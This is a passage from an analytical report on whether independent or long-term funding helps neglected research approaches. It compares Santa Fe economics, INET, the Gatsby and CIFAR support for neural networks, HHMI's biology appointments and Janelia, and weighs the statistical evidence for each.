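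Arthur became the programme's first director in 1988 and was more ambitious than Arrow. He and his colleagues wrote computer simulations in which many different buyers, sellers or firms each followed rules for making decisions and reacted to the others. His best-known example is about people deciding whether to go to a bar called El Farol, which is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. A forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because if they all expect the bar to be empty, they all go and it is full. Arthur argued that people in this position try out rules of thumb and keep the ones that have worked. With three colleagues he built an artificial stock market in which traders formed their expectations in a similar way.

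Mainstream economists had long ignored criticisms like Arthur's, arguing that nobody could investigate them with the rigour of standard mathematics. Simulation was supposed to remove this excuse. But it required economists to accept a new method as well as a new theory, whereas behavioural finance had only required them to look again at their own data.

It was also hard to build a school of thought at the institute. Its science board wanted researchers to visit briefly, start projects, and continue them elsewhere. Directors changed often and had different ideas about the programme's purpose. Santa Fe Institute's *SFI Economics Program*, a 1998 web page, lists just three researchers, and the two then running the programme had posts at Cornell and Wisconsin. Fontana thinks these changes of leadership probably stopped Arthur's approach from becoming the programme's main direction.

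The evidence that leading journals took up the work is thin. A reviewer wrote in 1998 that Santa Fe's ideas were slowly reaching them, and Fontana gives three examples. Arthur published a paper on competing technologies in the *Economic Journal* in 1989. The *American Economic Review* then published a paper on artificial agents by John Miller and the computer scientist John Holland, and in 1994 Arthur's paper on the El Farol problem. The two papers in the *Review* are six pages each. The 1989 paper is about increasing returns, and Arthur's ideas on that subject predate the institute. A proper test would count the papers using such models in the main journals each year, and separately count those by authors who had never been to Santa Fe.

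The Santa Fe programme moved back towards the mainstream. The introduction to its 1997 book presented the approach as a rival to neoclassical economics. Steven Durlauf, who co-wrote that introduction, edited the next volume with Lawrence Blume in 2006. They wrote that its models were not "any sort of rejection of neoclassical economics", because standard theory had been able to absorb Santa Fe's advances. A reviewer noted that the papers extended work that had already appeared in leading journals. Samuel Bowles, the last director, closed the programme and replaced it with one on the behavioural sciences.

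Blume and Durlauf considered this a success by more modest standards. SFI Press' *W. Brian Arthur* similarly claims that networks, agents of limited rationality and the evolution of institutions are increasingly mainstream subjects. They may well be, but Simon was writing about limited rationality in the 1950s, and behavioural economists were bringing their own version of it into the journals while Santa Fe's programme was running. The institute clearly pursued neglected work itself, but its effect on other economists was probably real but small, and hard to separate from the influence of Simon and the behavioural economists. Fontana does trace three lines of research to the programme, so some of what it started has survived its closure.

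### $130 million for new thinking

Soros pledged $50 million to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in October 2009. According to Philanthropy Impact's report of the launch, he complained that global finance rested on the "false premise that markets can be left to their own devices" and called for a new paradigm. By 2022 his Open Society Foundations had given INET $130 million, according to INET's *OSF and INET Complete 12 Year Collaboration on New Economic Thinking*. That is almost 16 times what Russell Sage had spent on behavioural economics by 2011, given over about half the time.

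The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) started with people who were already famous. INET's *Reacting to the Crash* describes an advisory board of nearly 40 prominent thinkers, including six Nobel laureates. The encyclopaedia article *Institute for New Economic Thinking* reports that the first round of grants in 2010 came to about $7 million, and that four groups led by board members received more than $3 million in addition. So about 30 per cent of this early money went to groups led by INET's advisers.

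These numbers support the criticism that INET funded people who were already established. There was a case for this, because economists could ignore an unknown critic more easily than Joseph Stiglitz or George Akerlof, who were both on the board. But a Nobel laureate already has a secure job and can study almost anything, so a grant is less likely to change what that person works on. Kahneman had advised Wanner to fund people whose work might still change.

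Other critics disliked INET's ideas. InfluenceWatch, a website hostile to Soros's politics, reports the objection that blaming financial crises on deregulation was hardly new. Philanthropy Impact pointed out that Soros was both funding INET and promoting his own theory, which is that markets affect how people see reality and that their beliefs then affect the markets. In practice, INET has worked with several schools of economics, including Marxian and New Keynesian ones, a wider range than the Sloan and Russell Sage programme had.

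INET also wanted to change teaching. tutor2u's *Soros launches new economic think tank* reported at the time that one aim was to make university courses less dominated by advanced mathematics and teach more about behaviour, politics and history. INET later supported CORE, a free introductory course written by economists from several universities. A textbook can reach far more people than a summer school for 30, but most of its readers will never do economic research, and those who do will still learn their methods in graduate school.

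Some of INET's money went to an established university. Oxford Martin School (2012) announced a centre at Oxford with more than 40 academics and a five-year budget of over $25 million from INET, the university and other funders. Santa Fe's tradition is also represented at Oxford. Five of the nine people who wrote the introduction to the fourth Santa Fe volume on economics list an Oxford affiliation.

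INET's effect on the profession is the hardest of the three to judge. The president of the Open Society Foundations said he was proud of its contribution to economic research, teaching and policy, but he was speaking for the main donor. The crisis that led Soros to found INET also gave economists a reason to study banks, debt and financial panics, whether or not INET funded them. An increase in such research after 2009 would therefore be weak evidence of INET's influence. A better test would compare its grant-holders with similar applicants it rejected, to see whether the grants changed what they studied.

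### What separated the outcomes?

The behavioural economists had the clearest success with the least money. The most convincing explanation is that other economists could check their claims with familiar methods. Grether and Plott set out to discredit a finding and confirmed it instead, which probably did more to persuade economists than another paper by Kahneman and Tversky would have.

This advantage had a drawback, because work that insiders can test easily often shares their assumptions. Bhide complains that behavioural finance, like the theory it criticised, assumes that prices follow stable statistical patterns, and so leaves out deeper uncertainty about the future. Simon's more radical version of behavioural economics stayed outside the mainstream. In the earlier example of approaches A, B and C, Santa Fe's models were closer to C, while behavioural economics resembles B, which adds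 variety but would fail along with A if an assumption they share proved wrong.

Placing young researchers in ordinary departments probably mattered too, because they could teach, supervise students and judge other people's papers for decades. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Santa Fe also ran workshops for graduate students, and most of its visiting economists had university posts to return to. The behavioural economists' students had an easier time afterwards because they had established journals and a large field, finance, in which to use what they had learned.

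Working in a separate place seems to have done these programmes less harm than writing for a separate audience. The older behavioural economists had no institute of their own, but they had their own society and journals, and the mainstream ignored them. Santa Fe's separate institute let Arthur pursue ideas that a young economist in a conventional department might have found too risky. The programme became more orthodox when its directors did, though it stayed in the same place. Funders face a trade-off, because people placed inside a field are more likely to change it but will tend to bring in ideas already fairly close to the accepted ones, since they have to persuade colleagues who control their promotion.

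Three cases can't show how often such programmes work. These three are well known because they had famous members, a rich donor or a striking success. If 20 foundations had each backed a small group of dissenting economists and only one group had prospered, historians would write about that one, and its methods would seem more reliable than they were. The programmes also differed in their ideas, timing, money and people, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a summer school or a separate institutional home. Much of the evidence comes from participants, who tend to remember their own decisions as important. A fairer test would use foundations' old annual reports to list every programme that set out to reform economics, then find out what happened to the forgotten ones.

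## Did independent funding keep neural networks alive?

Neural networks moved from the margins of artificial intelligence to its centre, an even more complete change than behavioural economics achieved. Two funders often get credit for keeping the approach alive while most AI researchers ignored it. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, which the British businessman David Sainsbury set up, funded a research unit in London from 1998. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit funded by governments and private donors, started a programme in 2004. Geoffrey Hinton was the first head of both the unit and the programme. Neither was a fully independent institute, since the London unit belonged to a university and CIFAR's members kept their university jobs, but each had its own funding.

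### Why most researchers gave up

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton describes a slow way to train a network, which is to change one weight slightly, keep the change if the network does better, and repeat this for every weight. He also describes a fast method, backpropagation, which compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error. Hinton and two colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986, though Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that others had found the basic idea first.

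The oldest rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In the 1990s, statistical methods such as support vector machines were easier for novices to use and matched or beat neural networks on many problems. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, explains why in a podcast interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*. Computer vision researchers had only a few thousand training examples. A neural network had so many weights that it could learn all of them perfectly and still fail on pictures it had not seen.

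So most researchers had a sound reason to prefer the rivals at the time. Their mistake was to treat a result about small datasets as a verdict on the whole approach. Yoshua Bengio, who worked on neural networks in Montreal, recalls in the same interview having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on the subject. The students feared that reviewers would reject their papers, which Bengio says happened quite often, simply because people no longer worked on neural nets.

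These are the memories of people who turned out to be right, and they don't include a count of rejected papers. The evidence that funders rejected the field is weaker still. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) shows that NSERC, Canada's ordinary science council, kept raising his main research grant, from $61,750 a year in 1993 to $82,500 in 1996 and $121,000 in 2002. But he was already famous, and a young researcher with the same ideas may have found it much harder to get money.

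### Ten million pounds in London

Hinton had left Britain in 1982, partly because he saw almost no chance there of doing research purely on how the brain computes. "You had to pretend to be doing something else," he told the journalist Helen Hague in 1998. Gatsby tempted him back to Britain, to University College London, with £10 million over ten years and no pressure to produce quick applications. *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* (Hinde, 1998) lists the other founding researchers as Peter Dayan, Zoubin Ghahramani and Zhaoping Li.

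This was core funding, which could be used flexibly for researchers, support staff and overheads, according to Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience*. Times Higher Education reported at the opening that the unit would employ 100 scientists, but it stayed much smaller. WB's 2005 web profile, *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, lists four faculty members, seven postdocs, twelve students and three support staff. Funding of £1 million a year came to roughly £38,000 a person.

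Hinton told Hague that the "Holy Grail" was an unsupervised learning algorithm that scales, meaning one that could build a model of the world from raw, unlabelled data and still work in large networks. He stayed in London only until September 2001, when he returned to Toronto. In 2002 he published contrastive divergence, a shortcut for training networks that learn to generate data like their examples. Because journals publish slowly, much of that work probably dates from his years in London.

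Gatsby's aim was to understand how the brain computes, not to defend neural networks against their rivals, and it brought together neural networks, statistics and neuroscience. Its research now includes kernel methods, the family to which support vector machines belong, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*. The unit has moved beyond its first director's agenda. That is a good outcome for a research unit, but it means Gatsby deserves only part of the credit for the agenda's survival.

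### Half a million dollars a year in Canada

Hinton told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. The fellowship ended in 1998, when he left for London. In 2003, after his return, CIFAR gave him $10,000 to write a proposal for a new programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It then granted $2.5 million for five years from 2004 and the same again in 2009.

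These are some of the sums in Hinton's CV, worked out per year:

| Funder | Period | Amount per year | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Development Foundation | 1982–1985 | US$154,000 | Hinton's project in Pittsburgh |
| Gatsby | 1998–2008 | £1,000,000 | The London unit |
| NSERC research grant | 2002–2006 | C$121,000 | Hinton's group |
| Canada Research Chair | Seven years from 2002 | C$200,000 | Hinton |
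| CIFAR | 2004–2014 | C$500,000 | The whole programme |

The two ordinary Canadian grants brought Hinton C$321,000 a year, while CIFAR's C$500,000 a year had to support a group spread over several countries. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) names eleven early members, including Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng. Split equally, the CIFAR money would have given each of the eleven about C$45,000 a year, with nothing left for meetings.

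An evaluation by the federal department ISED (2022) found that CIFAR mainly pays to bring researchers together, while the research councils pay for salaries and equipment. From 2004 to April 2012, Hinton organised or co-organised 17 CIFAR workshops and seven five-day summer schools, the first of which had 28 students. Membership of the programme was by invitation, and *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) reports that it included biologists, physicists and psychologists as well as computer scientists and engineers.

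The members had wide freedom to choose topics. They proposed to explain how the brain learns to interpret what it sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways. They held workshops on the perception of human motion, a type of inhibitory brain cell, and modelling data that change over time. Lecturers at the 2007 summer school discussed illusions of lightness and rivalry between the two eyes, according to CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007). A funder that wanted better image recognition by a fixed date would probably have cut much of this work.

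### From 2006 to 2012

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a fast way to train networks with many layers. They trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data, using contrastive divergence, so that each layer learned to represent patterns in the layer below. A researcher could then adjust the whole network for a particular task. Hinton taught the method's components that August at the programme's second summer school, according to the timetable that CIAR (CIFAR's earlier acronym) posted on *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006). This looked like much of what he had hoped to find in London.

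By 2009 Hinton's students were using such networks to recognise speech sounds, which drew the attention of technology companies. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won by a wide margin the ImageNet challenge, a contest to identify objects in photographs. *La revanche des neurones* (2018), a French history of the field, opens with a recollection of the result as an earthquake among vision researchers. Hinton and the students started a company that November, and Google bought its technology the following March. Google also gave Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and two colleagues a $1 million grant for 2013 and 2014, about as much per year as CIFAR had provided for the whole programme.

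But the network that won in 2012 learned from labelled photographs by backpropagation, not by the layer-by-layer method of 2006. Hinton had helped popularise backpropagation 26 years earlier, and MIT Technology Review attributes the delay to a lack of computing power. LeCun agrees that unsupervised pre-training and several other tricks had brought neural networks close to the older vision systems, but that large datasets, very large networks and fast computers then made these tricks unnecessary.

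The 2006 method, the most famous technical result of the years of patient funding, was therefore an intermediate step. It persuaded people that deep networks could be trained, and it gave students something to publish while they learned to train them. That experience supports the funders' claims better than the method itself does. Gatsby can claim to have paid for a period in which Hinton worked towards the method. CIFAR can claim credit for connecting researchers and for some of the students' training, but NSERC and the universities paid most of the routine costs. Hinton's slides credit both NSERC and CIFAR with funding the basic research behind the breakthroughs.

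### Would it have happened anyway?

Neural networks would almost certainly have survived without either funder. LeCun joined Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, in 1988 and trained networks to read handwriting. Bengio worked with him there in the early 1990s. LeCun later worked at the Japanese company NEC's laboratory in Princeton, where others continued to use neural networks for language after he left for New York University.

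Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, at Microsoft, published *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* in 2003, a year before CIFAR's programme began. They recommended getting the largest possible training set, expanding it with distorted copies of the examples, and using a convolutional network, LeCun's design for images. They thought a simple version would work without many of the complicated refinements then in use. The method that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 was similar, apart from its use of fast processors.

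Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, came even closer. They trained large networks by backpropagation on graphics processors, which video games had made cheap, and in 2011 they won a contest for recognising traffic signs. If Hinton's students had not entered the ImageNet contest the next year, someone else would probably soon have shown the same thing on a large collection of photographs. Neither CIFAR nor Gatsby created ImageNet or the processors. Hinton himself says that neural networks took off again with better hardware, more data and "a slight improvement in the techniques".

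CIFAR's researchers describe its influence more modestly than CIFAR does in its publicity. ISED asked members of all CIFAR programmes from 2016 to 2021 what would have happened without CIFAR's money. Only 24 per cent thought their research would not have taken place, while 63 per cent thought it might have, but with some loss of scope, quality or speed. The respondents had benefited from the money, only 30 per cent of those invited replied, and few worked on neural networks. Still, the view that research might have continued with some loss fits the case of neural networks well.

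The loss would probably have been greatest among students. A professor with a permanent post can keep working on an unpopular approach, but a student who expects rejection will choose another subject, as Bengio found. Workshops and summer schools let students meet well-known people who took the approach seriously, and eased the lack of critical mass that Kitcher's second model describes. When the results improved, companies wanted far more trained people than there were. Without CIFAR, there might have been fewer still, including in Canada, so the approach might have spread more slowly after its first big success.

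On the report's three tests, both funders supported neglected work, and better science clearly followed, but their effect on the rest of the field is harder to isolate. This is because other researchers finally changed their minds after a contest whose rules and data they already accepted. As with behavioural finance, sceptics could check the claim by their own standards. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that change came very fast once the demonstrations were "incontrovertible". The case supports the narrow conclusion that a small amount of long-term funding helped to hold a group together until outside conditions changed. It doesn't show that funding or patience can bring about those conditions.

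### Rival accounts of credit

Schmidhuber rejects the usual story that three persistent friends kept neural networks alive. In 2015 Hinton, LeCun and Bengio published a review of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in *Nature*. Schmidhuber's reply, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, calls them "three CIFAR-funded collaborators" who cite one another heavily and fail to credit pioneers from half a century earlier. The three men had jokingly called themselves a "conspiracy", which is where the title gets the word.

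Schmidhuber has an interest in the dispute, since his laboratory would gain from a history that gives more credit to earlier and European work. His complaint is also about who invented the methods, not who kept people working on them. But it exposes a drawback of CIFAR's design. An invited group that meets several times a year will know its own members' work best and cite it. When such a group succeeds, its members also write the history, and later funders may conclude that one small circle saved the field when several unconnected groups had kept it going.

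Funders can also overstate their early role. CIFAR's fortieth-anniversary page, *It's only impossible until it's not*, places Hinton in the first cohort of an AI programme that began in 1983. According to his CV, he was in Pittsburgh at the time and did not become a CIFAR fellow until 1987.

### The minorities nobody remembers

Neural networks are now the standard example of an unpopular idea that deserved patience, and people choose them because they worked. Suppose funders had backed 50 unpopular approaches, each with a 2 per cent chance of a great revival. The chance of at least one revival would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent. Historians would then write mostly about the one that succeeded, as with the economics programmes.

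Such funding could be worthwhile even with a low success rate. Backing all 50 at CIFAR's price of C$5 million each over ten years would cost C$250 million, about half of what the Perimeter Institute had received by 2016. One success on the scale of deep learning would easily justify that. But most revivals are worth far less, and a funder needs to know roughly how often they happen before deciding how many lost causes to support.

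CIFAR's history could supply some of the missing figures. It received nearly 300 outline proposals in its first worldwide call for ideas in 2014 and started four programmes. Its anniversary page describes discoveries in many subjects but doesn't list the programmes that closed without changing their fields. Biologists have compared patient and ordinary funding more fairly, but over grants of a few years, which is too short to judge whether a discarded approach will return.

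The earlier System Development Foundation grant has the same problem. Slashdot's *The Believers* repeats a story from the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in which a stranger phoned Hinton in the 1980s and offered to fund research that would either fail or take a long time to work. People still tell the story because Hinton's research did work. If the caller made other scientists the same offer, their results would show whether he had good judgement or was just lucky with Hinton.

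Hinton advises researchers to look for something that other people are doing wrong, and to keep working on it until they understand why their own view is mistaken. A researcher could follow this advice for a whole career on a hopeless idea. Hinton still follows it himself. From 2017 he published a series of papers on "capsules", groups of units meant to represent an object's parts and how they fit together. He was already eminent and had a post at Google, yet capsules have not replaced the ordinary networks he helped to make standard.

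## What do long grants and independent institutes in biology show?

Hinton and his colleagues were one small group, and we can't know how their careers would have gone with different funders. Biology allows better comparisons, because thousands of biologists do similar work under different funding terms. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared two groups of successful American biologists. One group had appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical charity. The other depended mainly on government grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

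Despite its name, HHMI did not gather these people in an institute. They stayed at their universities, so the study tests terms of funding and can't show what happens when somebody founds a new institute. But an independent institute could offer its staff much the same terms:

| | Standard NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A particular project | The scientist's work as a whole |
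| Length, according to the study | Three years | Five years |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If the funder says no | The money stops | Two more years of reduced support |
| Feedback | Some, at renewal | Detailed, from eminent scientists |

HHMI was more lenient at the first review in practice, ending 15.5 per cent of the appointments then and 28 per cent of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but no more likely to pass the first.

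Azoulay and colleagues use a small model to explain why freedom to change projects should encourage people to try new ideas. In the model, a conventional project has a 50 per cent chance of success in each of two periods. A new idea has a 40 per cent chance in the first period. Its chance in the second rises to 85 per cent if it succeeds in the first and falls to 10 per cent if it fails. A scientist who must choose one project for both periods chooses the conventional one, because she can expect 1.0 successes from it and only 0.8 from the new idea. If she may switch, she can try the new idea first and, if it fails, switch to the conventional project. Her expected number of successes is then 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.85) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.04, so starting with the new idea is the better choice.

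### 73 investigators and 393 prize winners

HHMI looks for people who are already doing unusually well, so a simple comparison with other biologists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, in the same branches of biology. These prizes are small and end after a few years, so the winners still needed NIH money.

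They then estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from sex, degree, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and earlier papers. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too good to match with anyone's and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. Each remaining prize winner got a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated chance, so a prize winner with a 50% chance counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. The preferred method compared the change in each person's output between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006, which removes differences between people that stay constant over time.

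By this method, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39 per cent, papers in the most cited 5 per cent of the literature by 55 per cent, and papers in the most cited 1 per cent by about 96 per cent. The two groups' output stayed close for the first three years and separated only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme after three years would have missed the benefit.

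HHMI investigators also had more failures. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if, after allowing for its age, it ranked lower for citations than anything its author had published before the appointment. HHMI investigators had 35 per cent more flops than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues consider this important evidence of exploration, because people who take bigger risks should have both more successes and more failures. If HHMI had simply picked very able people, they should have had more successes and fewer failures than the prize winners.

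This evidence is weaker than it looks. Before any adjustment, HHMI investigators and prize winners averaged almost the same number of flops, at 3.48 and 3.45. In the study's two weighted comparisons of the groups after appointment, HHMI investigators had about 25 per cent more papers and 31 to 37 per cent more flops. People who publish more papers will also tend to publish more weak ones, so most of the additional flops could come from the additional papers. A flop could also be a fairly ordinary paper. One of the three flops by Iva Greenwald of Columbia University ranked at the 50th percentile for its year.

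The most direct evidence of exploration comes from the standard subject keywords attached to papers in the main medical database. HHMI investigators' keywords overlapped about 10 per cent less with those of their own earlier work. Their keywords were also slightly newer, measured from the year each first appeared in the database. The difference in age seems to be about 2.7 per cent, or seven to eight months for keywords that are 23 years old on average. This difference was statistically clear in the preferred comparison but not in all the others.

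### What survives of the HHMI result?

José Luis Ricón argues on the website Nintil that the two groups were too different to begin with. Before appointment, the average HHMI investigator had 8.5 papers in the most cited 1 per cent, compared with 3.7 for the average prize winner. The weighting is meant to correct for this, but it can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. By a rough measure of fit, the data explained 16 per cent of the variation in who got an appointment. HHMI's judges also looked closely at candidates' work and plans, and may have seen promise that the data didn't capture.

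Ricón compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their returns over the past five years. Skilled managers and lucky ones have records that look the same, but the lucky ones later fall back to average. If HHMI's judges could recognise skill that the statistical matching missed, the prize winners would fall behind HHMI's appointees even if the appointments had no effect. Ricón notes that the matched prize winners' output of highly cited papers did decline, and that the study doesn't explain why.

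He also objects to the description of NIH grants as typically lasting three years. By 2011, when the study appeared in a journal, fewer than a tenth of them were that short. The three-year figure came from pooling grants that began over about three decades. HHMI renewed its appointments so often that the median investigator had 16 years of support. The study may describe the 1990s fairly well, but it doesn't show what would happen if today's NIH grants were two years longer.

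A simpler comparison of each group before and after appointment, without the weights, gives an increase of 44 per cent in the most cited papers instead of 96. The preferred estimate of 96 per cent is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 23 to 215 per cent. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but HHMI's terms probably did help, since the groups diverged only after several years, as one would expect if people needed time to start new projects. HHMI investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar, so the study can't separate the benefits of freedom from those of a bigger budget.

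The NIH has a similar programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of flexible money. According to Nintil, an evaluation compared the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with finalists who missed the award, and 94 experts rated the papers. Winners did about as well as HHMI investigators and better than the finalists, although the finalists had slightly weaker records beforehand. The same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulations, more citations in total.

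An earlier report on the award gives better evidence about what would have happened without it. Among applicants who did not win, 80 per cent did at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24 per cent did all of it. The award seems to have enlarged or sped up many unusual projects that researchers would have started anyway.

### Highly cited papers and new approaches

None of this shows that HHMI made biology more varied. A paper on a popular subject has more potential readers than a paper on a neglected one, so scientists can gain citations by moving to popular subjects. The keyword results are more relevant but have a similar weakness. If ten scientists working on ten different subjects all switched to studying the same new technique, their keywords would become newer and overlap less with their old ones, but the effective number of subjects would fall from ten to one.

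Azoulay and colleagues also measured the range of journals that cited each scientist, using the same sum of squared shares as the effective number of agendas. Their averages correspond to roughly 40 equally important journals for HHMI investigators and 31 for prize winners. This measure describes the breadth of a scientist's audience, which can be wide even when the method is very conventional.

Other researchers have tried to measure originality directly. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure* (2019) describes two kinds of score. A novelty score is high if a paper combines sources that rarely appear together, for example by citing an unusual pair of journals. A disruption score is high if later authors cite the paper without citing the works it built on, as though it had replaced them.

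One might expect original papers to score well on both, but *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports the opposite. Across 41 million papers, those with more novel combinations tended to be less disruptive. Novel papers typically carried a dominant idea into another subject, while disruptive ones replaced the dominant idea within a subject. In a monoculture, the novel papers might therefore be the dominant approach spreading. Each measure tells a funder something different:

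| Measure | What a high value suggests | Why the field may still be narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Many people used the work | Popular subjects have more people to cite it |
| New keywords | The scientist works on recent topics | Everyone may have moved to the same topic |
| Little overlap with earlier keywords | The scientist changed direction | The new direction may be more crowded |
| Novelty | The paper combines distant sources | It may extend the dominant idea |
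| Disruption | The paper displaced its sources | The field may settle on the new idea just as firmly |
| Effective number of approaches | People are spread across several approaches | The approaches may share an assumption |

Only the last of these measures variety across a field, and the HHMI study did not apply it to biology as a whole.

Long grants have a less impressive record on novelty than on citations. The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Commission set up in 2007, gives large grants for "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, used novelty to measure risk-taking and compared applicants before and after the funding decision. The abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022), reports no significant increase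 in risk-taking among senior grant-holders. Early-career grant-holders did take more risks, but only compared with applicants who failed at the second stage.

In *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science*, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz likewise found that grant-holders' research was no more novel than that of equally good applicants without a grant. A reply in Science|Business defends the ERC by pointing to its grant-holders' highly cited papers and Nobel prizes. Both sides could be right, since a funder can support excellent science without making it more novel.

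Job security may affect whether people use a long grant to take risks. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked professors what they would do with hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. This seems to conflict with the ERC result, where only younger researchers responded, but the ERC study measured what people published after winning a large, prestigious grant, not what they said they would do with a longer one. An institute that offers untenured people five years of freedom should at least consider what they will need to show their next employer.

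Core funding doesn't reliably produce novelty either. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a Japanese comparison of competitive project grants with funding that institutions distributed internally. Papers funded by competitive grants were more novel on average. Among low-status researchers, however, competitive grants were associated with less novelty, so internal funding may be most useful for people without a reputation to protect them.

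### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology and its imitator

HHMI later built its own institute, the Janelia Research Campus, which opened in Virginia in 2006. Its founding director, the biologist Gerald Rubin, joked that he could say where they had stolen every idea. The most important source was the Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge, England, which belongs to Britain's Medical Research Council. The LMB began in the late 1940s as a group in Cambridge University's physics department, and its scientists later worked out the structures of DNA and of proteins. The LMB's *About Us* page counts twelve Nobel Prizes for work done there.

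The LMB achieved most of this with very few people. Janelia's *Models of Inspiration* reports that it never had more than 250 scientists and support staff during its most famous period, 1950 to 1980. IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs* draws on interviews and archives, and reports a consistent style of management. Groups were small and had overlapping skills. They made their own scientific decisions, while a central committee paid for major technology and favoured equipment that several groups could share. Managers cared more about long-term potential than about the number of papers.

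The LMB does well on all three tests. Its scientists took on problems that needed many years, biologists elsewhere adopted their methods for reading DNA and making identical antibodies, and better science clearly followed. It is harder to say what would have happened without the LMB, since rivals elsewhere might have made some of the same discoveries a few years later. The LMB also always depended on government money, though the state let its scientists choose their work.

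Janelia copied the small groups, shared equipment and internal funding. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* reports an initial limit of six people per group, because Rubin thought that members of larger groups would talk only to one another. He also wanted group leaders to do experiments themselves. Some outside evidence supports small groups. Williams's *Bigger Is Not Always Better for Team Science* describes an analysis of tens of millions of papers and patents in which smaller teams produced more disruptive work. But the analysis defined a team as the people named on a paper, who may come from several large laboratories.

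Janelia's planners learned from laboratories that had succeeded, so they could not tell from these whether less successful ones had also had small groups and good canteens. The laboratories they learned from also differed in how they were funded. The Carnegie embryology department got half its funding from outside, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about 80 per cent, so a successful institute doesn't seem to need purely internal funding.

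HHMI planned Janelia's culture before it chose the research subjects. It chose brain circuits and new imaging methods, both of which it thought had too little support for their potential. Rubin and Erin O'Shea reviewed the results in 2019 in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*. Rubin still directed the campus and O'Shea was HHMI's president, so they were assessing their own organisation, but they describe its problems quite frankly.

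The best evidence on the first test is Janelia's work on tools. University scientists have little reason to spend years making a tool reliable enough for strangers to use, because hiring committees reward discoveries. Janelia's small laboratories could not do this work at the necessary scale either, so the institute created separate project teams and ran them rather like start-up companies. One team improved GCaMP, a family of proteins that glow when a nerve cell is active. Another mapped the wiring of the fly brain.

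By 2019 Janelia had sent fluorescent dyes to more than 900 laboratories, and a stock centre had distributed its specially bred flies to 1,500. This meets part of the field test, since the tools changed how other people worked. It is less clear whether they made the field more varied, because the flies let laboratories ask new questions but also gave them all the same method, with any faults it has.

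Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia passes a "deletion test", meaning that its work would not have been done elsewhere in the same time, but they offer no comparison to support this. The main alternative in 2001 was to increase the number of HHMI investigators at universities from 300 to 360. Rubin and O'Shea argue that Janelia added more variety than this would have, because those investigators seldom built tools for others or took on large joint projects. They expected it to take another ten years to learn how important Janelia's tools were, and thought the comparison with university work would be difficult even then.

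### No tenure, and an end date for each subject

Janelia doesn't offer tenure, but many of its recruits gave up tenured university posts to join. Under the 2019 rules, a new group leader gets five years, then another five after a successful review. After that, the best can take HHMI funding with them to a university, and the others get two years of support, worth about $1.5 million, while they move. These terms reduce the risk of working on something unusual. They could also spread Janelia's approaches to other places, since nearly all its scientists eventually leave.

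Janelia had its own money and no grant applications, but Rubin and O'Shea still report a "slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment", in which people concentrated on maintaining successful programmes and documenting their own achievements. This happened partly because scientists who expect to look for another job want papers that other employers will value. Resolution's founders expect urgent work in alignment to exert a similar pull.

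Janelia responded by limiting each research subject to 15 years and planning to start a new one every five years. By the end of the term, other funders should be ready to support a successful subject, and the institute has an agreed time to give up on a failed one. This would provide the temporary stubbornness that helped in Zollman's model. Rubin and O'Shea admit that a fixed term could close a productive programme too early, but they chose it because they did not think anyone could recognise the right time to stop when it came.

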